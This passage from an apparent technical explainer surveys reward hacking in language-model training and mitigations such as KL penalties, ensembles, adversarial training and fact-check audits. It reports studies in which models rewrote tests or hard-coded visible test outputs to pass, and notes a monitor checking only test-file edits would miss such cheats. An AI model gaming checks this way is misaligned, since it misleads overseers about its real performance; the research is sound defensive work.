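GARDO reached the same proxy scores as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. But applying the penalty to every image gave a better HPSv3 score on both tasks, and on composition GARDO's score ended below the original model's. Which is better depends on how much the team values the task the proxy measures.

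Part of the protection comes from the credit for diversity. Without it, HPSv3 on the composition task fell from 9.27 to 8.61. The paper also reports scores on five "unseen" measures, but two of them are the auxiliary models used to choose which images to penalize, so they fail the test in step 5. The selective penalty would not apply to an image that all three models overrate.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's own tokens, leaving the response unpenalized. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy was as good or better.

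### The assistant's four errors

Suppose the company adds fixes to the factual assistant in a common order: an ensemble, a KL or chi-squared penalty, adversarial training, and, finally, an audit by fact-checkers. These results are inferences from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Error | After the ensemble | After the penalty | After adversarial training | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
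| Random rating mistakes | Smaller | Same | Same | Smaller if new ratings join the old ones |
| Length bonus | Survives where members extrapolate alike | Padding stays rare | Smaller if the attacker finds padding | Corrected by ratings of good and bad long answers |
| Confident tone | Survives | Survives | Survives | Smaller |
| Stock phrase | Survives | Stays rare | Gone if the second reward model doesn't share the bonus | Gone if auditors look for it |

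The second column holds only if the penalty is strong enough. With a 3-point bonus and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy uses the stock phrase in 2% of answers, up from 0.1%. Lowering the coefficient to 0.5 raises that to 29%.

The confident tone remains until the audit because only the audit checks the facts. If the diagnosis had shown that tone caused most of the harm, the company should have started with the audit, and it might then have needed only a mild penalty.

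How often to audit depends on how badly training has gone wrong. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one on some training steps. Every tenth step was enough where training had stalled, but they needed the exact checker on every second step where accuracy had collapsed. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning. The assistant might likewise keep its confident tone while making fewer mistakes.

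### What stacking costs

Two constraints can together block a good answer that either one alone would allow. Suppose an unusual answer deserves 2 points more than the ordinary one but is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, it needs an advantage of 1.4 points to become equally common, so a 2-point advantage makes it the more common answer. If a disagreement penalty also subtracts 0.8 points because the answer is unfamiliar, the advantage falls to 1.2 points and the answer stays rarer than the ordinary one.

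In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing responses that a detector flagged as hacking did no harm when the detector was always right, but less accurate detectors tended to reduce coding performance. Tuning a combination of fixes also takes many runs. Three fixes with four possible strengths each give 64 combinations, or 192 runs with three seeds.

Strengthening a fix may add nothing. Tamber and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between policies trained with their medium and high levels of adversarial training. One fix may also replace another. Ackermann and colleagues got their best results from gradient regularization without the KL penalty. The team should therefore remove each fix in turn, repeat the planted-error tests, and drop any fix whose removal doesn't lower the true reward.

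### Signs of failure after release

Users' ratings are a weak check on the assistant, because users may like a confident tone as much as the original raters did. A better one is to keep fact-checking a random sample of live answers. With 300 answers a week, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% would be just large enough to stand out from chance. The team should also watch for these signs:

- The proxy reward rises or sits at its maximum while audited quality stays flat or falls.
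- The reward models agree more closely while auditors find more errors, which suggests that the policy has found an error they share.
- A trait that nobody targeted, such as the number of lists or citations, becomes much more common.
- One part of a combined score improves while another gets worse.

The last sign appeared when Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies. The model trained on the sufficiency check still cited nearly every feature, and only 70% of its citations were relevant. Yet it had the highest combined score of the six models, because the score also rewarded leaving nothing out.

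A hack can also change form on a new task. Khalifa and colleagues trained models that learned to rewrite the puzzle's tests, then gave them ordinary programming problems. The models wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code instead. For one model, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. A monitor that checked only for edited test files would have missed these cheats.
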